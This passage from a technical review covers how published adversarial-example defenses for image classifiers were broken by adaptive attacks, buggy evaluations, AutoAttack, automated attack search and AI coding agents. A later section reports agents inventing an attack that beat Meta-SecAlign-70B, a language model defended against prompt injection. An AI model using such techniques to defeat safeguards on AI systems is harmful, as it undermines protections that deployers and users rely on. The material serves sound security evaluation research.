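| several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The last two rows use an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back toward the original. This attack did not exist when the developers published their defense. But the first five rows use only techniques that were already available, and they account for most of the drop.

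Numerical errors also inflated the reported robustness of one defense, which used error-correcting codes. Its reported accuracy was nearly 40% at a bound of 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker can use that bound to turn every image into the same gray rectangle, so no classifier can exceed about 10% accuracy on ten equally common labels. The implementation squashed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice, which made the gradients unstable. Removing these steps and using a better loss cut accuracy from 57% to below 20% at the usual bound, and routine improvements took it below 5%.

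Training on weak attacks can also make a network less robust. ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network over 40%. The attack used in training did not average over the random pixel deletions, so training probably never included the worst adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding had failed in the same way two years earlier.

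### Maximizing the wrong loss

Gradient masking prevents an attack from reaching a high loss, but Tramèr and colleagues found that in several evaluations even the highest loss did not correspond to a successful attack. They call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. When a loss is inconsistent, even a perfect search for its maximum can miss adversarial examples.

The clearest case is asymmetrical adversarial training, which they had initially expected to withstand them. Its developers train a separate detector $h_i$ for each label $i$. In one version, the defense picks the label whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if even that score is low. The developers' adaptive attack maximized

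$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \ne y} h_i(x'),$$

the highest score of any detector for a wrong label. Suppose that the correct label is "cat" and the attack can reach either of two altered images:

| Image | Cat score | Dog score | Truck score | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | cat |
| altered image A | 15 | 13 | 11 | 13 | cat |
| altered image B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | dog |

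A perfect optimizer would choose A, which has the higher loss but still gets the correct label. It would reject B, which is a successful attack if a score of 4 is high enough for the defense to accept. Adding steps or restarts would not help, because the search already maximizes the loss.

Tramèr and colleagues chose a target label $t$ and maximized the difference

$$h_t(x') - \max_{i \ne t} h_i(x').$$

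With "dog" as the target, this is $-2$ for A and $+2$ for B, so the search ranks B higher. Once the target is ahead by a small margin, the attack raises only $h_t$ to avoid rejection. The full attack repeats this for every wrong label and keeps the best result for each image. It reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is below the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training.

In the other version, an ordinary classifier picks the label and only that label's detector checks the image. The original attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all wrong labels. If the classifier now labels the cat a dog, the attack may use its limited changes to raise the truck detector's score, which has no effect on the result. Targeting the same wrong label in both stages cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. Doubling the steps and adding ten random restarts lowered the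 defenses' accuracy by only one more percentage point, which is some evidence that these figures are close to the true robustness.

### k-Winners-Take-All: slopes that hold only over tiny distances

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng designed k-Winners-Take-All (2020) to make gradients useless on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

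Suppose $k = 2$ and a layer produces 5, 3, 2.9 and 1. The next layer receives 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a slight change to the image turns the 3 into 2.94 and the 2.9 into 2.96, the next layer receives 5, 0, 2.96 and 0. In the version Tramèr and colleagues tested, each layer keeps only a tenth of its outputs, so tiny changes to the image cause many such switches. The loss stays roughly constant over a very short distance and then jumps. A gradient describes only the slope before the next jump.

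The original tests used gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and no repetitions, plus transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of the network. Xiao and colleagues considered transfer attacks the strongest black-box attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time and so can seldom disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%. Xiao and colleagues claimed 50.0% accuracy for the adversarially trained version of their defense.

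What the tests left out was any attack that looks past the jumps. Running PGD for 400 steps did not help, because the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack found adversarial examples only by chance. In the conference version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues describe measuring how the loss differs between points farther apart. With $M/2$ random changes $\delta_j$, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ equals the perturbation bound, an estimate of this kind is

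$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j\,\big[L(x+\delta_j, y) - L(x-\delta_j, y)\big].$$

If brightening a certain pixel tends to raise the loss across many random trials, $g$ points toward brightening it, whatever the local gradient is. (The longer version of the paper prints a formula that averages gradients instead, which would still miss the jumps and does not match the description in the conference version.)

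With $M = 20{,}000$ and 100 steps, this takes about two million runs of the network per image. The attack reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adding k-Winners-Take-All thus removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides. The estimate needs only the network's output probabilities, not its weights, so a patient black-box attacker could have used it.

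### Mixup Inference: averaging the results of failed attacks

Mixup Inference, by Pang, Xu and Zhu (2020), blends each image with others before classifying it. For an input $x$, the defense draws 15 images $s_k$ that the classifier would label differently, and averages the scores for the blends:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} z\big(0.6\,x + 0.4\,s_k\big).$$

This shrinks the attacker's changes, so a pixel altered by 8 color levels differs by only 4.8 in the blend. The developers also hoped that adversarial changes work only close to the original image, so that mixing in a distant image would disrupt them.

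The developers' strongest classifier, which they had already trained adversarially, kept 42.5% accuracy without the blending. With the blending, it kept 63.4% against an attacker unaware of the defense and about 57% against the developers' own adaptive attack. Much of the paper's main text dealt with the unaware attacker. Tramèr and colleagues thought it suspicious that knowing about the defense helped the attacker so little.

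In the paper's appendix, the developers described an attack that averaged gradients over many blends, but their code ran PGD several times on the same image and averaged the finished adversarial examples. If one run brightens a pixel by 8 levels and another darkens it by 8, the average leaves the pixel unchanged. When the separate runs all fail, there is little reason to expect their average to succeed. The developers used their knowledge that the defense was random, but their attack never searched for one set of changes that works across many blends.

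At every step, Tramèr and colleagues drew new blends, computed gradients through the whole defense and moved the image along their average. Fifty steps reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The blending had appeared to add about 14 points of robustness, but under this attack it added only 1.4. The true gain may be smaller, because the attack took so much computation that they did not try more steps or repetitions.

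### Turning a Weakness into a Strength: four objectives at once

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu et al., 2019) detects adversarial images using two properties of natural images. Random noise seldom changes how a classifier labels a natural image, yet an attack can change the label in a few steps. The detector therefore rejects an image if adding noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. Images that are only just misclassified tend to fail the noise test, while those misclassified with high confidence tend to fail the step test.

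For their adaptive attack, Hu and colleagues added up four terms:

$$L = \lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4.$$

$L_1$ rewards a wrong label, $L_2$ rewards stability under noise, and $L_3$ and $L_4$ reward images whose label an attacker could change in a single step. The last two have no usable gradient, so the attack approximated them with BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four at once. They suspected that $L_1$ outweighed the others because only its weight was adjustable, and that the attack therefore put little weight on evading the detector.

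They also noticed that, at a bound of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with Carlini and Wagner's loss, although the two normally differ by a few points at most. They traced the gap to Hu and colleagues' code, where PGD used the gradient's actual size instead of only its sign. With cross-entropy, that size can be 0.00001 or less when the classifier is confident, so the attack barely moved.

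The replacement attack has no combined loss at all. It first runs 100 steps of ordinary PGD to make an image $x'$ that the classifier gets confidently wrong, and then considers the images on the line between it and the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the image is usually too far past the boundary and fails the step test. Just past the boundary it fails the noise test. Often there is a point in between that passes both. Trying 1,000 evenly spread values of $\alpha$ took minutes per image and sometimes missed this point, which could lie below $\alpha = 0.0001$. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used a binary search. If the current image is too far from the boundary, the search moves toward the original, and if it is too close, it moves away. If the image fails both tests, the search starts over with a new $x'$. (The paper prints the two moves the wrong way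 round for its definition of $\alpha$.)

This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector rejected none of the images. The detector also counted its steps with the unusual version of PGD, so the count depended on both the size of the gradient and the distance to the boundary. Hu and colleagues told Tramèr's group that they had left out the sign deliberately, but Tramèr's group thought the defense would probably have been more effective with it.

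## Why authors' attacks fell short, and the remedies tried since 2020

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses with tools that were also available to the developers, whose own attacks had done much worse. Experiments show that attack searches often fail without warning and that evaluation code contains serious bugs. Other explanations, based on habits and motives, rest mostly on the judgment of a few experienced attackers.

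### Searches that fail without warning

Whether the search failed or the model is robust, the program runs to the end and returns images that the classifier still labels correctly, so the two cases look the same.

The best evidence that developers often overestimate their defenses' robustness comes from Croce and Hein, who ran AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks, on 49 non-randomized models from published defenses. AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of them. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those. AutoAttack uses no knowledge of how a particular defense works, so a tester could have found these overestimates with a better general search, without designing an attack for each defense.

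Croce and Hein blamed two features of ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size, which the tester has to choose. In their experiments the loss usually leveled off after a few steps, so an attack with 1,000 steps was not necessarily much stronger than one with 50. The other is the cross-entropy loss. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to label $i$ and $z_i$ is its raw score, the gradient is

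$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

As the model becomes certain of the correct label $y$, both $1-p_y$ and every other $p_i$ approach zero, so extreme confidence masks the gradient.

Across 43 models, PGD with a well-chosen fixed step size reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. Adjusting the step size automatically reduced it to 54.00%, and replacing the loss as well reduced it to 48.53%. The loss therefore seems to have been the bigger problem, though this comparison understates the harm from a bad step size because the fixed one was well chosen.

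Randomness in a defense can also disrupt an attack's search. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, removed it from three defenses by reusing random values for every image. Two were about as robust as before. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating network. Its robust accuracy fell from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed noise pattern.

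But alternating among three fixed patterns brought DiffPure back to 88%. An attacker who knows the three patterns could average over them, so some of the 21-point gap probably comes from the alternation disrupting the attack rather than from robustness. Lucas and colleagues advise developers to avoid randomness where they can, and note that it helps an attacker who can resubmit the same image. If a randomized classifier labels an altered image correctly 95% of the time, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is about 60%.

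### Borrowed attacks and missing explanations

Tramèr and colleagues write that developers of new defenses commonly reuse an "adaptive" attack that beat an earlier defense, without considering how to change it for their own. An attack reused this way is static, even though it was designed to be adaptive against the earlier defense. They don't count how often this happens, so the claim is an informed impression from reading many evaluations.

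Tramèr and colleagues also suspect that attack papers are partly to blame because such papers usually present only the final, successful attack, without showing which attacks failed first or how the researchers worked out why. They therefore described their own work on each defense from their first reading of the defense paper onward, including their initial hypotheses. If their suspicion is right, developers who read such accounts should go on to run better tests, but Tramèr and colleagues offer no evidence on that.

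In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues argue that good advice existed but was too hard to apply. They say developers mostly neglected the 2019 guidelines, and they cite the thirteen broken defenses as later work, although the sparse Fourier defense dates from 2018. Applying the guidelines also takes a good deal of judgment, which is difficult for anyone who has not broken a defense before.

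### Sabre and the line that disabled the attack

Sabre, by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, shows how much a single bug can matter. The defense filters noise out of an input and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper in 2024. Diallo and Patras reported that Sabre reduced the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at the usual perturbation bound.

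Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found the cause in the evaluation code, which used BPDA and so computed the attack's gradients as if the filter did nothing. BPDA helps when a step has no usable gradient, but Sabre's filter had one, and BPDA discarded it. When Carlini changed one line to remove BPDA, accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 5% on MNIST. Running the attack for 100 steps instead of 7 reduced MNIST accuracy to 0% as well.

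Diallo and Patras accepted that the attack worked and then revised the code three times. Carlini broke each revision with a similarly small change.

| Version | What obstructed the attack | Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unnecessary BPDA | remove it | 0% |
| Second | rounding with a misleading gradient | add BPDA | 0% |
| Third | rounding with a zero gradient | skip the rounding when computing gradients | 0% |
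| Fourth | unknown | step in the opposite direction | 4% |

The second version had an especially odd fault. It rounded each pixel value and tried to keep the rounding differentiable, but the code in effect computed

$$r(x) = \mathrm{round}(x) - c\,x$$

for a small constant $c$. Rounding is flat between jumps, so the slope there is $-c$. The output rises overall as the input rises, yet the gradient is negative almost everywhere and points the attack away from the adversarial examples.

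The evidence from the later versions is a little weaker. For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself, and his attack succeeded only 21% of the time on MNIST, where every pixel was rounded to 0 or 1. In earlier work, rounding alone had already limited attacks to a 13% success rate, so Sabre added nothing there. Carlini did not establish why reversing the step broke the fourth version. None of this affects the original break, because it used the published code.

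The reviewers should have noticed warning signs in the paper. Sabre correctly classified 83.57% of unaltered speech recordings but 95.68% of those altered by a 20-step attack. It also scored 92.66% at a bound of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image solid gray. When Carlini gave the 2019 checklist to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, and told it which parts of the paper to look at, it identified both problems.

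Diallo and Patras replied that the filter also removes noise from attacked inputs, and that a theoretical limit at 0.5 does not guarantee that any attack will find the images in question. By giving the second answer, they conceded that the score measured the attacks rather than the model.

Their reply also revealed a misunderstanding over the word "adaptive". They had written that Sabre was nearly as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones, but they meant attacks that try several standard methods on each input and keep the most successful, as AutoAttack does. They had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre to future work.

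One case isn't enough to tell how common such bugs are, but they also occur in tools that many researchers share. Pintor and colleagues found one in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The code returned the last image in the search, so an attack that found an adversarial example partway through but ended on an image that didn't fool the model would count as a failure.

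### What developers and reviewers want

Carlini and colleagues urge developers to doubt their own defenses, quoting the physicist Richard Feynman's warning to researchers that "you are the easiest person to fool". This could happen because developers look for a bug when their defense scores badly but may stop checking when it scores well.

The record of overestimates does not prove such a bias, however. An attack that stays within the bound can only overestimate robust accuracy, so an unbiased tester's mistakes would also push the scores up. Mistakes about rival methods would be better evidence of bias. Diallo and Patras reported that adversarial training kept about 30% accuracy on MNIST at a bound of 0.3, where the known figure is about 90%. They explained that they had trained the model with 7-step attacks instead of 40-step ones. This error also favored their own defense, Sabre, but it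 is only one example.

Carlini also blames reviewers, who he says are more tempted to accept a paper that claims near-perfect robustness than one that claims a marginal gain. He notes that the same conference had accepted another defense with a visibly flawed evaluation the year before. That shows reviewers missed errors, but not that claims of high robustness influenced them.

The results that Croce and Hein collected contain a counterexample. Among their 25 CIFAR-10 models with a bound of $8/255$, the highest claimed robust accuracy was 68.7%, and ICLR had rejected that paper. But the same results show why a preference for high numbers would do harm:

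| Claimed robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| 68.7% | 36.45% |
| 66.9% | 26.93% |
| 62.5% | 59.53% |
| 60.6% | 36.64% |
| 58.6% | 29.35% |

These are the five highest claims in the group, and four were badly wrong. A faulty test is one of the easiest ways to get an outstanding score. Anyone who picks papers by score, whether a reviewer or a company choosing a defense, will therefore pick a disproportionate number with faulty tests, even if every developer is honest.

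Researchers have little incentive to show that a published defense fails. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break many at once. They cite a 2022 study by Francesco Croce and others of nine defenses that adapt while classifying an image. The website RobustML invited anyone to submit attacks on listed defenses, but too few people did so for the site to keep up with the field, according to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) in *RobustBench*.

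### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack is meant to prevent failed searches by removing the need for tuning. Its version of PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation bound. At set intervals, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far. The search therefore explores widely at first and then concentrates on the most promising area.

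Croce and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy loss in one of the attacks. With the model's scores sorted from the highest, $z_{(1)}$, downward, their basic version is

$$L(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Suppose the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 3. The loss is $-2/7$, or about $-0.29$. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 makes the model look far more confident but leaves the loss unchanged, so extreme confidence no longer makes the gradient vanish. One of AutoAttack's four attacks uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn. It was the most dependable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best one on any model.

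For randomized defenses, AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at each step. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported in all nine randomized cases that Croce and Hein tested, and more than 10 points lower in seven. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on each model submitted to the leaderboard instead of relying on the developers' figures. They also list the results of stronger attacks that other people find. By 2021 the site had more than 120 evaluations, and the top CIFAR-10 model had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

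The close agreement depends partly on which defenses RobustBench accepts. It excludes models that have generally zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimization loop for each image. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack is reliable against these designs, and that most of these designs only make gradient attacks harder. They promised to relax the rules if a reliable standard test appeared. In the meantime, the rules exclude thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning, random resizing and Defense-GAN, the kinds of defense that researchers had most often misjudged.

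### Tests for a failing attack

Pintor and colleagues tried to detect when an attack is malfunctioning. They defined six kinds of failure, each with a warning sign that a program can check.

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | the gradient is zero or produces an error | use BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | the loss varies by 10% or more among 100 random points very near the image | average over random draws |
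| Faulty code | the search found an adversarial example but returned another image | return the best image found |
| Search too short | the last 10 steps still made at least 1% of the total progress | use more or larger steps |
| Attack not adapted | the image fools a simplified model but not the real defense | include the whole defense in the attack |
| Search stuck | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | use a different loss |

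The fifth sign gives testers a way to measure whether an attack is adaptive. If a tester attacks the classifier without its detector, and the detector then catches the resulting adversarial examples, the program reports the mismatch. The remedies for the first four failures are fairly mechanical, but the last two require someone to devise a better objective, which Pintor and colleagues acknowledge is hard to automate.

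They used the signs to re-evaluate seven defenses and found that the claims for six models from a widely used benchmark might also be unreliable. The third version of Sabre would have shown the first sign, since its gradient was exactly zero. The second version's gradient was misleading but not zero, so it would not have shown that sign, though an attack with no limit on how much it changed the input might have exposed it.

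An evaluation can trigger none of the signs and still be wrong. The original attack on asymmetrical adversarial training ran on the real defense and increased its loss, but a higher loss did not mean a better attack. At least the first five signs could easily miss this problem. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has no bugs.

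### Searching for an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses. This is a good argument against relying on one fixed attack, but it does not rule out a program that builds a different attack for each defense.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, wrote such a program. They noticed that people build most adaptive attacks from the same few components, and had the program search through combinations of them:

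1. It looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack, by removing layers or replacing their gradients with BPDA.
2. It tries 64 combinations of attack method, loss function and settings on 100 images.
3. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack is left.
4. It sets aside the images that this attack beats and searches for another attack on the rest, normally until it has three.

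The program never needs to understand the defense. It tests every candidate on the real model and keeps what works.

On 24 defenses, it did about as well as AutoAttack in 14 cases and left accuracy 3 to 51 points lower in 10. The largest gap was on a detector-based defense by David Stutz and colleagues:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 77.64% |
| automated search, three attacks | 39.54% |
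| the developers' own adaptive attack | 36.9% |
| the developers' attack plus black-box attacks | 31.6% |
| automated search, eight attacks | 26.87% |

The program started with no information about this defense and eventually beat the defense's designers. It also came close to experts' results elsewhere, reducing accuracy to 3.07% on Turning a Weakness into a Strength, where Tramèr's group had reached 0%. The attack it used there was rather weak, and worked because it did not make the classifier suspiciously confident.

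The program sometimes needed more than its normal time limit. On the adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All, it reduced accuracy only from 64.91% to 63.56% within that limit. With at least ten times as long per image, it reduced accuracy to 17.70%, which is one of the ten large improvements.

Yao and colleagues used only components that people had invented, and they thought automated methods could not invent truly new attacks. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, made a similar distinction for attackers who see only a model's labels. They compare an attack to a device with knobs. Their system set the knobs using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, but they called inventing new knobs "intractable to automate yet".

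### How a standard suite becomes a static test

An adaptive attack is designed after the defense, but a developer who tests with AutoAttack knows exactly which attacks it will use before finishing the defense. AutoAttack adjusts its step sizes to each model, but its methods and objectives stay the same, so it is a static attack in that respect.

A developer can exploit this without meaning to. Suppose a team tries 50 variants of a defense and publishes the one that scores highest under AutoAttack. That variant may score well because it has fewer adversarial examples or because it happens to disrupt AutoAttack's four attacks. As a field competes more closely on one test, high scores on it become less trustworthy. Croce and colleagues anticipated this problem when they set up RobustBench. They invited outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks and added a warning that appears when AutoAttack's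 result may be unreliable.

Leading RobustBench models showed little sign of the problem in 2021. Yao and colleagues' program lowered the accuracy of five of them by at most 0.08 points. But this check was not very independent, because all the attacks the program found for these models were variations on AutoAttack's own version of PGD. The models also used adversarial training, which does not usually interfere with gradients.

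AutoAttack is much less reliable for unusual designs, as the 77.64% for Stutz's defense shows. For that comparison, Yao and colleagues had extended AutoAttack with BPDA so that it could run on defenses with non-differentiable steps. Diallo and Patras's evaluation of Sabre, which included AutoAttack, shows another limit. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks have to get their gradients from the developer's code, and a bug there can disable them all at once.

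A defense is less likely to withstand Yao and colleagues' program by accident, because the program assembles a new attack for each defense. A developer could still end up with a defense that resists every attack the program can build from its components, so people would have to keep adding components.

### AI agents that write attacks

An AI agent built on a language model can read a defense's code and write a new attack, so it is not limited to a fixed list of components. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well agents do this. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defenses with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' work, often because it relied on outdated software. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified defenses from a teaching course.

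The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the usual bounds. It breaks a defense if it reduces accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered images. A program can score the attack by counting the errors, so nobody has to judge its quality.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that worked in four stages. With the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got this far on the 51 research implementations:

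| Stage | Defenses |
|---|---|
| runs the defense correctly | 31 |
| obtains a gradient | 22 |
| succeeds with a single-step attack | 13 |
| succeeds with a multi-step attack | 11 |

Many failures came from outdated software rather than the difficulty of adaptive attacks. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses that used an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain. Among the other 35, the success rate was 31%, compared with 21% for all 51. But the agent never managed to fix a misleading gradient, which is the central skill in most of the adaptive attacks described here. Giving the agent a published attack on the same defense also did not improve the success rate much. So in early 2025 there was still a good deal of truth in the 2020 claim.

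Agents improved quickly. A later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses, and that a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching exercises. These models are now several generations old, so agents in late 2026 could probably score much higher.

A perfect score may be impossible. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network falls from 87.14% to 44.04%, just over half its original level. A defense that keeps this much accuracy correctly counts as unbroken. The 63% of defenses that survived therefore include an unknown share that are robust, along with breakable ones that the agents failed to break.

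By 2026, agents were also inventing attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes how agents such as Claude Code and Codex repeatedly wrote and tested new attacks on language models, using a library of more than 30 earlier attacks and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. One of their attacks succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a language model trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in its input, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier automated method.

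Both earlier groups had considered this kind of invention out of reach. However, the attack on Meta-SecAlign was not adaptive in the strict sense, because the agents developed it on unrelated models for a different task, and it then also worked on the defended model. An agent that could also study the defense might do better on harder targets. *Claudini* proposes that developers run such a search against their own defenses as a minimum test before claiming that those defenses are robust.

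## 2017 to 2023: defenses that publish the method and hide a key

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep a small, replaceable key secret. From 2017 on, several groups tried to defend image classifiers this way, publishing the whole method and hiding only some random numbers as the key. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the defense except the key.

### Two tests for a secret

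In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to justify anything they hide. At a minimum, a secret should be easy to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract through queries.

One of their examples, a defense that adds the same random vector to a network's output scores every time, fails the second test. Suppose an attacker who knows the network calculates that an image should score 5, 2 and 1 for three labels, but the system returns 5.3, 1.6 and 1.2. The attacker can subtract the calculated scores from the returned ones to get the secret vector, which is 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2.

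The guidelines do not apply the tests to weights or training data, but the results of earlier attacks suggest how these would do.

| Secret | Easy to replace? | Safe from queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | no, retraining is slow and gives a similar model | no, the system's answers can train a substitute |
| Training data | no, and similar data often serves the attacker as well | doubtful, since the answers depend on it |
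| Fixed random seed | yes, unless the model was trained with it | depends on how the system uses it |
| Fresh random values | yes, the system replaces them for every input | yes, old values reveal nothing about new ones |

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator and determines its output. Choosing a new seed takes almost no time, but a network trained on images altered with the old one has to be retrained.

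A secret can pass both tests and still give little protection. Unlike someone trying to read an intercepted enciphered message, someone attacking a classifier may not need the key, because they only have to find an image that gets the wrong label. Attackers may also be able to defeat some language-model defenses without knowing the secret prompts they use.

### MagNet's random choice among autoencoders

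In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) borrowed from cryptography the idea of a large and varied set of keys. MagNet places autoencoders in front of a classifier. Some act as detectors and reject an image if they reconstruct it badly. Another, the reformer, replaces the image with its reconstruction, which the classifier then labels.

Meng thought white-box attackers would be very hard to stop, and found that the reformer failed completely against one. The paper therefore concentrates on a "graybox" attacker who knows the autoencoders' structure, training data and training procedure, but not their parameters. To make the parameters unpredictable, MagNet trains $n$ autoencoders and picks one at random for each device, session or image. Training minimizes

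$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, a_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\Big(a_i(x), \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j(x)\Big),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the $i$-th autoencoder's reconstruction and MSE is the mean squared difference between two images. The first sum penalizes poor reconstructions, and the second rewards autoencoders for differing from their average.

Meng tested eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was essentially 0% when the attacker had prepared the images for the autoencoder in use, and 90% to 94% when they were prepared for one of the other seven. Picking the autoencoder at random gave an accuracy of about 81%, as expected if the attacker guesses right one time in eight.

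The secret is only three bits, enough to choose one of eight autoencoders, and the attacker in the test prepared for just one of the eight. Meng acknowledged that an attacker could try to fool all eight at once but did not test this. Meng also removed the detectors, because the attack could handle only one network, and used barely misclassified images, which tend to transfer poorly.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, supplied the missing test. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and looked for a single image that would get past all of them. With $R_j$ for their reformers, $D_j$ for their detectors and $\tau_j$ for the score above which a detector rejects an image, they minimized

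$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(R_j(x'))_i - Z(R_j(x'))_t,\, -\kappa\Big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\, 0\big).$$

The first sum is Carlini and Wagner's usual loss for making a classifier prefer the wrong label $t$, taken over the reformers. The second is zero when no detector rejects the image. They also made their own detectors stricter than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of natural images instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed would have some margin on the real system.

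| Images | Success against MagNet | Distance with no defense | Distance with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

In a set of MNIST examples covering every pair of digits, the attack failed only once, when trying to make a 7 pass as a 6. The defense did force the attacker to make changes that were 37% and 50% larger.

The attack worked without extracting MagNet's parameters because autoencoders that learn the same task from similar images can be fooled in similar ways. Carlini and Wagner advised anyone claiming security against an attacker who lacks the parameters to test with images made to fool a copy of the defense, rather than images made to fool only the undefended classifier.

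### Attackers who can try again

Fresh random values pass both tests for a secret, but attackers can average over them or resubmit the same image. Lucas and colleagues call the advantage from resubmitting the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. Resubmitting works for an attacker who needs only one success and can retry with little effort or risk.

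MagNet's random choice makes a convenient example. Leave out the detectors, and suppose the system picks one of its eight autoencoders anew for each submission. An image prepared for one of them succeeds whenever the system picks that one. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is then at least

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^N.$$

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
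| 1 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 93% |

If each device instead kept one autoencoder permanently, the image would work every time on one device in eight and fail on the other seven, however often it was repeated.

The general argument is similar. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a randomized classifier labels image $x$ correctly. If its developers draw the random values once and keep them, its expected accuracy is the average of $p(x)$ over the images, however often the attacker tries. With fresh values, the share of images that survive $N$ attempts is the average of $p(x)^N$. This is lower unless every image is always right or always wrong. (The paper states the inequality for each image separately, but there it can fail, because the fixed values may happen to get that image wrong.)

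Lucas and colleagues checked this on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and calculated the effect of repeated attempts. In every case, the randomized version was less robust than one that reused the same noise, even with the usual 100 copies per vote. The gap grew with the number of attempts.

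Randomized smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee of robustness when the noise is reused. An attacker who learned the noise could in principle prepare for it. In the researchers' tests, however, knowing the noise hardly helped the attacker when at least five copies voted.

### Transforming images with a secret key

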